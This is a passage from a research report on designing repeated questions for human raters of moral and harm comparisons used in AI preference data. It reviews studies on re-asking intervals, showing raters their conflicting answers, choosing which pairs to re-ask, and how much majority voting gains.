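Most annotation researchers who repeat items do so too soon to rule out that annotators remember their first answers. Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed 56 papers and found that 15 don't give enough information to work out the interval between the first and second asking. Most of the others repeated items within a single session. Many published figures for self-agreement are therefore probably too high.

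Two of the reviewed papers tested how the time between the first and second asking affects consistency. Li and colleagues (2010) had annotators match words to their translations, then repeat the task after one week, two weeks or a month, and found that consistency fell steadily. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) studied ratings on a scale, with gaps ranging from a few minutes to a few days, and also found more inconsistency after longer gaps. Neither result shows whether people forgot their answers or changed their minds, and neither task involved moral judgments.

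In the hate speech study, where the gap ranged from two to eight weeks, Abercrombie and colleagues saw no clear further decline in consistency after two weeks, and they suggest that a two-week gap may be long enough. But with only 22 people, this is a weak test. If half had returned early and half late, the two groups' consistency would have had to differ by about 13 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The word-matching results suggest that two weeks may be too short, since consistency was still falling at one month.

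A two-week gap before asking again is a reasonable convention, not an established threshold. With a longer gap, fewer people repeat their first answer from memory, but more drop out and more actually change their views. A developer could test for the effect of memory by repeating some pairs on the same day and others two weeks later. If the same-day answers match the first answers much more often, memory is a likely reason.

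### Showing people their conflicting answers

Letting people undo an answer is not enough to make them reconsider it. Participants in the kidney study used the "go back" button in under 2 percent of trials, perhaps partly because the confirmation window didn't mention that they had picked the other patient before.

People revise far more often when they can see the conflict between their answers. The best evidence comes from economists' studies of choices about money. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments. The students saw the same choice in several formats, for example as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the same overall odds.

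When a student's answers conflicted, the software showed both on one screen and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. Students who said the choices should match could then settle on either option, keep both answers after all, or switch both. Finally, they confirmed the result and gave a reason.

The 237 students who took part in two sessions made their answers consistent in 46.0 percent of conflicts. When the researchers showed them pairs of answers that already matched, the students changed only 1.9 percent of those pairs. This shows that students didn't revise merely because someone asked them to look again. It doesn't rule out that they revised to seem consistent, because a student who wanted to seem consistent would also fix the conflicts and leave the matching answers alone.

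When their choices formed a cycle, the students could rank the options or tick a box saying they didn't want to. They gave a ranking in 72.9 percent of 591 cases. Any ranking removes the cycle, even one made at random, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds. Among those who declined, 45.6 percent said they didn't know what they preferred, and only 15.0 percent said the options were equally good.

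A second session two to four weeks later provided a better test. If reconsidering helps people find out what they prefer, their final answers in the two sessions should match more often than their initial answers. Agreement rose only slightly, from 68.1 to 72.2 percent, or from 72.5 to 77.7 percent among students who saw the same sums of money both times. Even in the second group, reconsidering removed only about a fifth of the disagreement between sessions. Within the first session, by contrast, the median number of inconsistencies fell from six to two. The students were partly finding out what they wanted, but their consistency improved much more within a session than between sessions.

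Benjamin and colleagues found that the students' revisions made their answers more consistent without systematically changing how much risk they accepted. A developer who shows raters their inconsistent answers should check whether most revisions favor one kind of reply. If they do, the screen that points out the inconsistency may be steering the raters.

### Changing the answer or dropping the rule

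People can also resolve a conflict by deciding that consistency doesn't matter. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, that option. Participants first selected general rules for making choices on their behalf, then chose between gambles for real money. They then saw every case in which their choices broke one of their rules, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

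One rule was that a person who picks an option from a pair should always pick it from that pair. It's the closest match to re-asking a moral comparison, and 85 percent of participants selected it. Nearly half of them then broke it. Another rule prohibited cycles. As a control, the researchers also offered the opposite of each standard rule, such as picking the other option next time.

| Rule in conflict with choices | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
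|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair, same answer | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| No cycles | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

Participants clearly disliked contradicting themselves on identical pairs. But when their choices conflicted with an absurd rule they had selected, they changed the choices to obey it 20 percent of the time. Some revisions in favor of sensible rules may therefore also be obedience.

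The problem looks worse in a follow-up with 500 online participants, who resemble paid annotators more closely than students do. It tested a rule called independence, which says that mixing the same third gamble into both options shouldn't change which one a person prefers. Participants changed their choices to fit this rule in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 percent. Independence is hard to grasp, so people might do better with a simple repeated pair. Still, a revision is poor evidence of a considered view if people are equally willing to revise toward the opposite rule.

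Participants who scored below average on a test of reflection, which measures how well people resist tempting wrong answers, were more likely to change their choices to fit independence (36 percent) than to drop the rule (17 percent). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) narrowed the original conclusion in *Reconsidering mistakes* by reanalyzing the data rule by rule. They found good evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two rules, the rule against cycles and the rule that adding a third option shouldn't change a person's choice between the first two. They found no such evidence for the rule about identical pairs, but that may be due to a lack of data, because the original experiment produced only seven conflicts with the opposite rule.

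Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the procedure and got nearly the reverse result. They left out the absurd rules, which might have made the standard ones look good by comparison, and called each rule a "choice assistant" instead of a "decision rule". They also let participants revisit all their choices, including those that broke no rule. About 70 percent of the violations the researchers could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that participants kept the choices and ultimately didn't endorse the rule.

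Two other features of the experiment, besides the new wording, could also explain the result. The researchers picked gambles in which a person might break a rule to avoid regret, so participants had better reasons to stand by their choices. Their consistency rule also covered gambles with the same odds but different layouts, rather than identical pairs. Still, the experiment shows why people who are shown that their choices conflict should be allowed to keep them. Someone might give a kidney to Ann over Ben because she has children, to Ben over Cal because he would live longer, and to Cal over Ann because he has waited longest, and defend all three choices.

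### Letting people withdraw an answer

Health researchers use a milder form of confrontation, in which people remove answers they no longer accept but don't have to replace them. The EQ-5D questionnaire describes a person's health by five aspects, such as mobility and pain. To value each state of health, researchers ask how many years in full health would be as good as a longer life in that state. People answer inconsistently if they value one state above another that is at least as good in every aspect and better in some.

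*Assessing the Use of a Feedback Module* (Wong, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure in which participants value ten states, then see them ranked according to their own answers and can mark any that seem out of place. The researchers exclude the marked answers, and participants can't value those states again.

*Evaluation of Split Version and Feedback Module* (2018) reports that this step cut the share of people with inconsistent answers from 17.8 to 10.6 percent in the Netherlands, and from 31.8 to 22.3 percent in Hong Kong. Deleting an answer can remove an inconsistency but never create one, so some improvement was bound to happen, and the drop alone doesn't show whether people removed the right answers.

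People in the Netherlands and Hong Kong probably did better than chance at choosing which answers to remove. In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off for the German population*, 40 of 100 people removed at least one answer, and 6.7 percent of all answers were removed. Deleting that many at random would remove about 13 percent of inconsistent pairs of answers. If people in the Netherlands and Hong Kong removed answers at a similar rate, the falls of 40 and 30 percent are too large for random deletion.

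The option to withdraw an answer could also help with moral comparisons, since it lets raters admit that an answer was wrong without inventing a firm preference. But they may withdraw answers just because the comparison is hard, which would leave the dataset with too few close calls.

### When asking changes the answer

Pointing out people's inconsistency when asking them again can change the opinion the researcher wants to measure. When the students in the retirement experiment explained their revisions, they said 45.7 percent of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4 percent of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted.

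Even a false record of someone's opinion can influence them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey about moral principles and current issues. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had opposed government surveillance of email seemed to have supported it. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69 percent failed to notice at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of the answers they had given minutes earlier.

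This is a strong reason not to show raters a single recorded answer and ask them to confirm it. They may defend the answer even if it came from a misclick. Showing two conflicting answers is safer because the record doesn't favor either answer, although raters may still feel they have to pick one.

Earlier questions can influence later answers even without a confrontation. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which people read moral cases affected their verdicts. Professional philosophers were as susceptible as everyone else, and the order also affected which general principles they endorsed afterward. A rater may therefore answer the same pair differently the second time because different pairs came before it. Randomizing the order prevents this from favoring one side across many raters, but each rater's answer can still depend on what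 they have just read.

A defender of confronted repeats can reply that they are sometimes meant to change the answer. A hospital writing a transplant policy may care less about what its doctors ordinarily say than about what they would say after noticing a contradiction. Benjamin and colleagues explicitly assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would want after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning.

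In a famous precedent, the economist Maurice Allais showed the statistician Leonard Savage a set of gambles, and Savage's choices violated his own theory of rational choice. After thinking it over, Savage changed his preference and said he had corrected an error. Sugden (2020) and his coauthors defend Savage's reasoning, but deny that it supports the idea that behavioral scientists can identify and counteract errors in other people's choices. Savage reached his verdict by his own reasoning, and someone else could see the same conflict and reasonably stand by both answers.

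Reflection also doesn't reliably remove the influences that make people inconsistent. In a later experiment, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case before answering. Order effects were no smaller for these participants than for the others. A developer who wants considered judgments should therefore check on a later occasion whether those judgments are more consistent than the original answers were, as the retirement researchers did.

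### A protocol for one flagged pair

In the restaurant example from the start of the report, one reply gives practical advice and the other refuses but insults the person. Suppose a rater said the insult is more harmful, but a fitted model predicts that this rater would choose the advice. The developer could proceed as follows.

1. **Repeat the pair blind.** After at least two weeks, show the rater the same replies with the text unchanged and the positions swapped. Mix them with new pairs and with a few repeated pairs that nobody flagged, which show how often this rater changes an answer anyway. Don't mention the earlier answer or the model's prediction.

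2. **Leave a matching answer alone.** If the rater picks the insult again, that is some evidence that the model is wrong about this rater. Telling them what the model predicted would only add pressure to change.

3. **Finish the blind repeats before revealing a conflict.** If the rater picks the advice this time, wait until they have answered every other hidden repeat. Once they know that pairs come back, they may start trying to remember their answers.

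4. **Show both answers neutrally.** The screen could read: "You have compared these replies twice. Once you chose the first as more harmful, and once the second. What do you think now?" Offer five responses: the first reply, the second reply, equally harmful, can't decide, and "it depends on what harmful means". Don't say which answer came first.

5. **Include some pairs without a conflict.** Show a similar screen for a few pairs on which the rater's two answers matched. If the rater changes many of those as well, the screen itself is probably prompting revisions. Keep the whole set short, since Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs that people leave more conflicts unresolved as they tire.

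6. **Ask for the reason last.** The rater may explain that they were thinking about harm to the user on one occasion and harm to the restaurant on the other. In that case both answers may be sound, and the developer should ask about the two kinds of harm separately.

7. **Keep all three answers.** Record the date of each one and whether it was blind or confronted. The developer can use the confronted answer as the rater's considered view, but should leave it out of any estimate of the rater's propensity, because the rater gave it after seeing the other two.

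## Which inconsistent pairs should be asked again?

Which pairs to ask again depends on what the developer wants to learn. Repeating random pairs shows how often people change their answers. Answers to which a fitted model assigns a very low probability are the most likely to be mistakes, and close calls reveal the most about a person's priorities. Nobody appears to have compared these methods on real people's moral judgments, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and from tasks such as labeling images.

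### Another answer or a new pair?

A developer with room for one more question could also ask about a pair that nobody has judged yet. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) simulated this choice. They took 12 standard datasets with known labels, made some labels wrong at random, and trained a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) on each. In the dataset about mushrooms, when labels were right only 60 percent of the time and the classifier already had 100 examples, getting more labels for those examples helped more than adding new examples. When labels were right 80 percent of the time and there were only 50 examples, adding new examples helped more.

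Asking the same question again helps because a majority vote can correct a wrong label. If each of three independent labels is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1−p). This raises accuracy from 60 to 65 percent, from 80 to 90 percent, or from 95 to 99 percent, so repetition helps little when labels are nearly random or nearly perfect.

In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) argue that classifiers are often more accurate when every label goes to a new example, though relabeling is sometimes extremely important. In *Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016), they write that relabeling tends to help when labels are moderately noisy, the budget is small, and the model is flexible enough to fit many different patterns.

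For moral comparisons, the case for new pairs is probably stronger than these simulations suggest. Sheng and colleagues found that relabeling becomes more worthwhile as new items become more expensive, but software can generate hypothetical kidney patients or chatbot replies for almost nothing. Their repeated labels also came from different simulated workers who made independent mistakes, whereas a real person asked twice may remember their first answer. A developer who only wants a better model should therefore often collect new pairs. Asking again makes more sense for measuring how much people waver or for checking individual answers that matter a lot.

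### Random repeats as an audit

The simplest rule is to pick recorded answers at random and ask the same people about those pairs again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that preference datasets include items repeated across sessions, mainly to detect non-attitudes.

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often answers change in the whole dataset. If the true reversal rate is 20 percent, 100 repeats will usually put the estimate within eight percentage points of it, and 400 within four. The other rules can't provide this figure because they select for unusual pairs. The random sample also gives the developer a baseline for the other rules. If people change 30 percent of the answers that a model flags and 25 percent of answers picked at random, the model is only slightly better than random selection at finding answers that people will change.

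Random repeats are an inefficient way to find mistakes, though. If 5 percent of answers are slips, 400 repeats will include only about 20 slips.

An audit also shows which people contradict themselves most, so a developer could drop them instead of asking anyone again. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points out of 100. They take this as a sign of how much unreliable answers distort the data. But the inconsistent raters were also more lenient, and the measure of inconsistency penalized them for some reasonable distinctions between prompts, so removing them may have removed a point of view along with the noise.

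### The least certain pairs

Another approach is to repeat the pairs whose answers seem least certain. Choosing those with the most evenly split answers so far is the obvious method, and Sheng and colleagues give it as an example of what not to do. It helps at first but eventually does worse than giving every item the same number of labels.

The split-record rule can repeat pairs when the person's preference is already clear and skip pairs when it is still uncertain. Someone who has picked Patient A 600 times out of 1,000 almost certainly leans toward A, but the rule would keep repeating that pair because the answers are mixed. It would never repeat a pair after three answers that all favored Patient A, even though the person could still lean toward B.

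Sheng and colleagues replaced the split with the probability that the majority answer is wrong. Suppose we start by treating every propensity to answer A, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After three answers for A, there is a 6 percent chance that the person leans toward B. After two for A and one for B, the chance is 31 percent, and after 600 for A out of 1,000, it is far below one in a million.

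Another method tested was to pick the items for which a fitted model's predictions were least certain. A further method combined both kinds of uncertainty by taking the square root of the product of the two scores. The table shows the resulting classifiers' average accuracy across the 12 datasets when 40 percent of incoming labels were wrong.

| Which items got more labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
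| All items equally | 73.7% |
| Items with uncertain recorded labels | 76.4% |
| Items the model was unsure about | 78.8% |
| Items uncertain in both ways | 79.5% |

The combined rule beat equal repetition on all 12 datasets. The model's uncertainty alone was less dependable, giving the best result on three datasets but doing slightly worse than equal repetition on two.

The simulation behind these results gave every label the same chance, below one half, of being wrong, an assumption that doesn't hold for moral comparisons. Under that assumption, enough extra labels would eventually settle any item, though it could take dozens if 40 percent of labels were wrong. But people reverse close calls much more often than easy pairs. If someone has no leaning on a pair, more answers will never reveal one, and a rule that selects the most uncertain pairs will keep choosing that pair.

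Lin and colleagues describe a related problem with always asking about the pair the model is least sure of. If the person has already judged that pair and gives the same answer again, the label doesn't change, so the retrained model doesn't either, and the rule picks the same pair again. In their experiments, this rule often got stuck in such loops while more useful examples went unlabeled. Giving some weight to the certainty of the recorded labels helps, but they prove that with too much weight, the rule never repeats a question.

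### When informative questions mislead

Choosing each question according to what a model still needs to know is called active learning. Developers usually use it to choose new questions, but a rule that picks repeats by the model's uncertainty relies on the same reasoning. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, identify three assumptions behind it:

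- The person's preferences stay the same throughout and don't depend on the order of the questions.
- The model is of the right kind to describe how the person decides.
- The person's answers contain only limited noise.

They tested what happens when each assumption fails, using simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons. Most of these simulated people scored each option by adding up weighted features, much like the kidney models described earlier. The researchers compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. One picked the comparison closest to the point where the fitted model's prediction switched from one option to the other. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the comparison expected to give the most information about which of many possible models was correct.

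The researchers broke the first assumption by changing each simulated person's weights once, partway through. Some started using only their most important feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some got entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions within 10 or 20 comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both kinds of active learning often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, until the end.

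Active learners recovered slowly because they chose each question based on earlier answers. Suppose a person cares mostly about years of life gained for the first 20 questions, then starts to care mostly about dependents. An active learner will have estimated how many extra years outweigh a dependent, and will keep asking about pairs near that point. Those pairs are no longer close calls for the person, so the answers are less useful. With random questions, some answers are also outdated, but they don't affect which question is asked next.

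The second assumption fails if, for example, a person gives lower priority to anyone over 50 but the model adds up points for each year of age. Active learning then selects pairs that would be informative if the model were right. It had little or no advantage over random questions when simulated people used simple if-then rules, when many features affected each other's importance, or when people relied on many features that weren't in the model.

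When noise affected only the answers, so that people's weights stayed fixed but they made more errors on closer calls, the Bayesian method still beat random questions, even with a lot of noise. But if people drew slightly different weights for each question, active learning lost its advantage at almost every noise level.

Real people may resemble either case. Among the less consistent participants in the later kidney study, 55 had fairly steady weights and 153 had shifting ones. Active learning should suit the 55 better, but a developer could identify them only after they had answered questions in several sessions. The simulations are also only a rough guide, since Keswani and colleagues used randomly generated weights and sudden changes. They suggest remedies, such as giving recent answers more weight or ignoring the first few, but most of these require knowing in advance which assumption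 will fail.

### Pairs in cycles

When answers form a cycle, the developer has to decide which one to check. Suppose someone picks Ann over Ben, Ben over Cal, and Cal over Ann. Suppose also that these answers have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 of matching the patient the person really prefers, and that exactly one is wrong. The chance of each possibility is proportional to the probability that one answer is wrong and the other two are right:

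| Wrong answer | Calculation | Result | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann over Ben | 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.60 | 0.027 | 6% |
| Ben over Cal | 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.60 | 0.057 | 13% |
| Cal over Ann | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 | 0.342 | 80% |

The choice between Cal and Ann is therefore the one to ask about again. Two wrong answers can also produce a cycle, but allowing for that only slightly raises the chance that the answer about Cal and Ann is wrong, to 82 percent.

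Asking again won't necessarily resolve the conflict. If the person again has a 60 percent chance of picking the patient they prefer, they will switch to Ann 56 percent of the time. If they switch, the chance that the original answer was wrong rises to 86 percent. If they pick Cal again, that chance is still 73 percent, because one repeated answer on a fairly close comparison is weaker evidence than the two confident answers that contradict it.

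The probabilities in this example can't all come from one Bradley-Terry model. If Ann beats Ben 95 percent of the time and Ben beats Cal 90 percent of the time, the model implies that Cal beats Ann less than 1 percent of the time. A developer would need separate evidence about each answer, such as how strongly the person said they felt.

More importantly, the calculation assumes that the person has a ranking and made a mistake. If someone answers all three pairs at random, the answers form a cycle a quarter of the time, with no mistake to find. The formula would still identify one answer as the mistake if it happened to look less reliable than the others. Asking all three pairs again is a better test. Under any Bradley-Terry model, the chance that three fresh answers form a cycle in one particular direction is at most one in eight, and it is that high only when the options are tied. If the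 same cycle comes back several times, the person is probably comparing the patients in a way that no ranking can capture.

Cycles are better at exposing big mistakes than small ones. Suppose a person's answers to all 45 pairs among ten patients follow a clear ranking, except that they once picked the lowest patient over the highest. That answer creates eight cycles, one with each patient in between. No other answer appears in more than one of them, so the developer should repeat the pair that appears in the most cycles. If the person had instead reversed two adjacent patients, there would be no cycle, because the answers would fit a slightly different ranking. This is useful if the aim is to find slips, since slips on distant pairs are the ones that another answer can correct.

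The method works only if the same options appear in several pairs, and in AI preference data they often don't. If each prompt has only two replies, and people compare them only with each other, no cycle can form.

Decision researchers have long used a version of this check for judgments of degree. In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed, a person says how many times more important one option is than another. If A is twice as important as B, and B is three times as important as C, then A should be six times as important as C. Saaty's consistency index measures how far a whole table of such judgments departs from this rule:

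CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options and λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals n if all the judgments are consistent with each other and is larger otherwise. The consistency ratio is CI divided by its average for randomly filled tables (0.58 for three options). By convention, a ratio above 0.1 is too high, and *3MO-AHP* (2022) treats results above that limit as invalid.

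In the example, someone who says that A is three times as important as C, rather than six times, gets a ratio of 0.05 and passes. Someone who says twice gets 0.12 and fails, even though their judgments still put A first, B second and C third. Someone who says that A is 1.2 times as important as B, B is 1.2 times as important as C, and C is 1.2 times as important as A gets only 0.03 and also passes, although these judgments form a cycle. The ratio measures how well the stated amounts fit together, not whether the options can be put in order.

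When a table fails, the usual remedy is to calculate the weights that best fit all the judgments, find the judgment that deviates from them most, and ask the person to reconsider it. This requires at least four options, because with three, all the judgments deviate from the best-fitting weights by exactly the same factor. People who revise the most deviant judgment also usually move it closer to their other answers, which improves the ratio whether or not the original judgment was sincere.

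### Confident conflicts with a model

A developer who wants to correct mistakes should look for answers that a fitted model considered very unlikely, rather than pairs it was unsure about. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a model on the recorded labels, using methods that make it less likely to memorize mistakes.
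2. Score each item by how surprising its label is to the model, and subtract a penalty for how unsure the model is about the item.
3. Show the highest-scoring item to different people, one after another, until one label has a majority.
4. Move to the next item, retrain the model from time to time, and stop when the money runs out.

For a choice between two options with one recorded answer, the score simplifies to

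(1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. In a Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm is the number of points by which the model prefers the other option. An answer to which the model gave a 5 percent chance scores 2.8, one with a 25 percent chance scores 0.8, and a coin toss scores 0. Close calls therefore come well below confident conflicts.

Bernhardt and colleagues simulated the procedure on photographs and chest X-rays that several people had labeled. The procedure needed 2.5 times fewer new labels than random selection to make 90 percent of the photograph labels correct, and three times fewer for the X-rays. In another test, 40 percent of the labels were wrong at the start, and between 87 and 98 percent of the images the procedure picked were mislabeled.

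They also tried a standard active-learning rule that picks the items on which different versions of a model disagree most. Classifiers trained on the relabeled data improved just as much, but the rule corrected fewer wrong labels. Before choosing a rule, a developer should decide whether the goal is to improve a model or to correct a dataset.

The method fails when people make the same mistake consistently, because the model learns to predict it and it is no longer surprising. If most labels are wrong, choosing labels at random can work better. Moral labels pose a more basic problem, since a surprising answer may be a sincere minority opinion. In *MM-SCALE*, people changed only 6.9 percent of the moral ratings they were asked to reconfirm because a model's rating differed, far below the 87 percent for the photographs. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since even a fairly small difference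 triggered a request, which went to the person who had given the rating. But the photographs also had an accepted right answer, unlike the moral situations.

Developers have started to use similar methods for AI preference data. In *RLTHF*, an AI model first labels all the pairs, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support or contradict each label. They reverse the most strongly contradicted labels without asking anyone and send the next most doubtful ones to people. They then train a new reward model on the corrected pairs, together with pairs whose labels the old model's scores strongly supported. After several rounds, the labels were about as accurate as those in a fully human-labeled set, with 6 to 7 percent of the human work. The tests used summaries of online posts and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness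 comparisons.

Reversing a label without asking again is fairly harmless here, because the label came from an AI model. If a person had made the moral judgment, reversing it this way would record an answer they never gave, even though they might defend their original one.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) works at a larger scale, with about a million pairs in its first stage. People label a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, AI models label a much larger set, and the researchers test a reward model trained on the AI labels against the human ones. Where the reward model does badly, they look for more samples to annotate. This directs human effort to where the model is weakest, though it doesn't ask the same person a question again.

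Other developers use software to repair the data instead of asking again. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, defines cleaning as finding wrongly annotated pairs and then removing them or correcting their labels. It assumes that every pair comes from either a reliable source or an unreliable one. A close call doesn't fit this assumption, because a person can judge it carefully and still answer differently next week. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference data often has no true label to check an answer against.

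### Conflicts with other raters

If nine people say that one reply is more harmful and a tenth picks the other, the tenth is an obvious person to ask again. This rule doesn't require a fitted model, and most datasets with several raters per pair already contain the information needed to apply it.

The tenth person may be wavering or may hold a settled minority view, and a blind repeat can help show which. One repeat can't settle it for one person, but if a developer repeats many such conflicts and most of the answers change, most of the conflicts probably came from wavering.

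Wavering accounted for about 40 percent of the disagreement on one disputed pair in the kidney study, compared with about 80 percent of the disagreement over labels in the offensive-language study. This suggests that the rule will find many more unstable answers among labels of offensive posts than among choices between patients.

Developers risk treating dissent as an error to fix. Asking only the dissenters again would tilt the results toward the majority, so developers should also repeat the pair for some people who agreed with the majority. Discarding disputed pairs has a similar drawback. Ghafouri and colleagues object that filtering out items with high disagreement as "low quality" also removes genuinely complex cases.

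### Answers with the most influence on the model

Some answers affect a trained model much more than others, so a developer could ask for those first. In Lin and colleagues' method, impact sampling, a program trains one version of the model for each answer a person might give and counts how many predictions on other items would change. It then requests the label that could change the most predictions.

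A method that chooses questions by the impact of a single new answer would rarely repeat a question. If a person has already picked A twice, one answer for B wouldn't change the majority, so its apparent impact is zero. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate the impact of changing the majority and divide it by the number of answers needed to do so. They also use the largest possible impact instead of the average, because a model trained on poor labels may assign too low a probability to the answer that would correct it.

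Impact sampling clearly beat rules based on uncertainty in simulations with labels that were 75 percent accurate. With real workers' labels, it did significantly better at judging whether a sentence said that someone was born in a particular place, but not at recognizing elliptical galaxies. It also took more than seven hours to choose 1,000 sentences, or about 26 seconds each, which is roughly how long a person would take to label one. Retraining a modern reward model twice for every candidate would be impractical.

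*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids the retraining by using influence functions, which estimate how much a model's errors on a trusted set of comparisons would grow if one training answer counted slightly more. The answers that would increase the errors most are the ones to check. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons by reversing some labels to favor longer or more flattering replies. Influence functions found the altered labels more reliably than several other methods, including asking GPT-4o to identify them.

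The method was also applied to the original labels, and human annotators considered 47 of 100 flagged pairs mislabeled. But Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons. If "mislabeled" only meant that the annotators preferred the other reply, they might also have rejected about 37 of 100 randomly chosen labels.

The trusted set determines which answers look harmful. Min and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a set of good short replies reveals which raters always prefer long ones. With moral comparisons, whoever supplies the trusted answers decides whose judgments seem mistaken. If the trusted raters all think an insult is worse than advice on how to avoid paying a restaurant, the method will flag people who consistently think the opposite.

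### Comparing the rules

| Pairs to ask again | What the rule finds | How it fails | Tests on moral labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | The overall reversal rate | Finds few mistakes for the money | Yes, for measuring reversals: people relabeled whole sets of hateful texts |
| Least certain | Close calls | Keeps returning to pairs with no settled answer | Simulated moral choices only |
| In the most cycles | Answers that break a clear ranking | Misses reversals between neighbors; coin flips also form cycles | None found |
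| Confident conflict with a model | Slips and misreadings | Flags sincere minority views; misses shared mistakes | Ratings in *MM-SCALE*; *RLTHF* used data that includes harmlessness |
| Conflict with other raters | Ambiguous pairs and dissent | Can treat dissent as error | None found for choosing repeats |
| Most influence on the model | Answers that pull it away from a trusted set | The trusted set decides who is wrong | None found; Min and colleagues used helpfulness data |

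A developer can combine these rules. Suppose a developer has recorded 20,000 harm comparisons and has money to repeat 1,000. About 400 repeats could go to a random sample, which would measure the reversal rate to within about four percentage points. Most of the rest could go to confident conflicts, with a limit on repeats of any one pair so that the program doesn't keep choosing the same one. If people change those answers hardly more often than the random ones, the model is mostly finding sincere disagreement, and the developer should stop using it to choose repeats. Close calls should get a large share only if the goal is to learn how each person weighs one consideration against another, and asking new close calls may serve that purpose as well as repeating old ones.

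It also makes sense to check the answers used to test a model before those used to train it. In an example from Bernhardt and colleagues, one classifier's true accuracy was 69.9 percent and another's was 65.8 percent. When 40 percent of the test labels were wrong, the better classifier scored 45.9 percent and the worse one 46.5 percent, so a developer would have picked the worse one. After the researchers relabeled a fifth of the test set, the better classifier scored higher.

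## How many times should a pair be asked, and when should asking stop?

Asking three times is usually enough to find a person's most common answer, provided they have a clear leaning and answer afresh each time. When the choice is close, even asking seven times adds little. People also repeat many of their own errors, so asking the same person again tends to help less than it would if their answers were independent.

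### What a majority vote gains

If a person's propensity q stays fixed and each answer is independent of the others, the majority formula from the previous section applies to that person's repeated answers. The table uses this formula and extends it to five and seven askings.

| Chance of the usual answer each time | One asking | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 57% | 59% | 61% |
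| 0.70 | 70% | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| 0.86 | 86% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Someone with q = 0.55 would have to answer about 270 times before their majority answer was 95 percent reliable. Few developers would pay for that, and the result would be of little use because the person hardly cares which option wins.

Asking a third time only when the first two answers differ gives the same verdicts as always asking three times, because two matching answers are already a majority. This takes 2 + 2q(1−q) questions per pair on average, which is 2.24 for q = 0.86 and never more than 2.5.

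The 95 percent figure is too high for a group whose *average* stability is 86 percent, as it was for the disputed kidney pairs that Boerstler and colleagues repeated. If half the group never change their answers and the other half have q = 0.72, the majority of three answers matches the person's usual answer 90 percent of the time. Repetition can't improve the first half's 100 percent, and it raises the second half's rate only from 72 to 81 percent.

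### When the same error comes back

Independence is the weakest assumption in these calculations. Suppose someone with q = 0.86 remembers their first answer and copies it half the time. The majority of three is then right 88 percent of the time instead of 95, and no number of askings gets it much above 89 percent. If the first answer was the unusual one, the person will give it again 57 percent of the time, so further repetition tends to confirm it. ("Right" here means matching what the person would usually choose without the influence of memory.)

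A fixed misreading has a similar effect. A rater who takes "harmful" to mean "rude" will always pick the insulting refusal as more harmful than the advice on leaving a restaurant without paying. Suppose misreadings like this make a rater wrong every time on 10 percent of pairs, and on each of the other pairs the rater has a 95 percent chance of giving the answer they would reach on reflection. A single answer is then right 85.5 percent of the time and the majority of three is right 89 percent of the time, but asking more times can't raise accuracy above 90 percent.

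A developer who assumes this rater's errors are independent becomes more confident each time the rater repeats an answer. After three identical answers, the developer will put the chance that the answer is right at 99.5 percent, when the true chance is 89 percent.

People do repeat their errors in tasks where researchers can check the answers. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) showed 113 people 80 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants judged every pair three times in one session. They were right 81.8 percent of the time in the first round, and combining each person's three answers raised this to 84.0 percent. If the errors had been independent, combining the answers would have raised it to about 91 percent. The published figures imply that people got about 6 percent of the pairs wrong all three times, roughly ten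 times as many as independent errors would produce.

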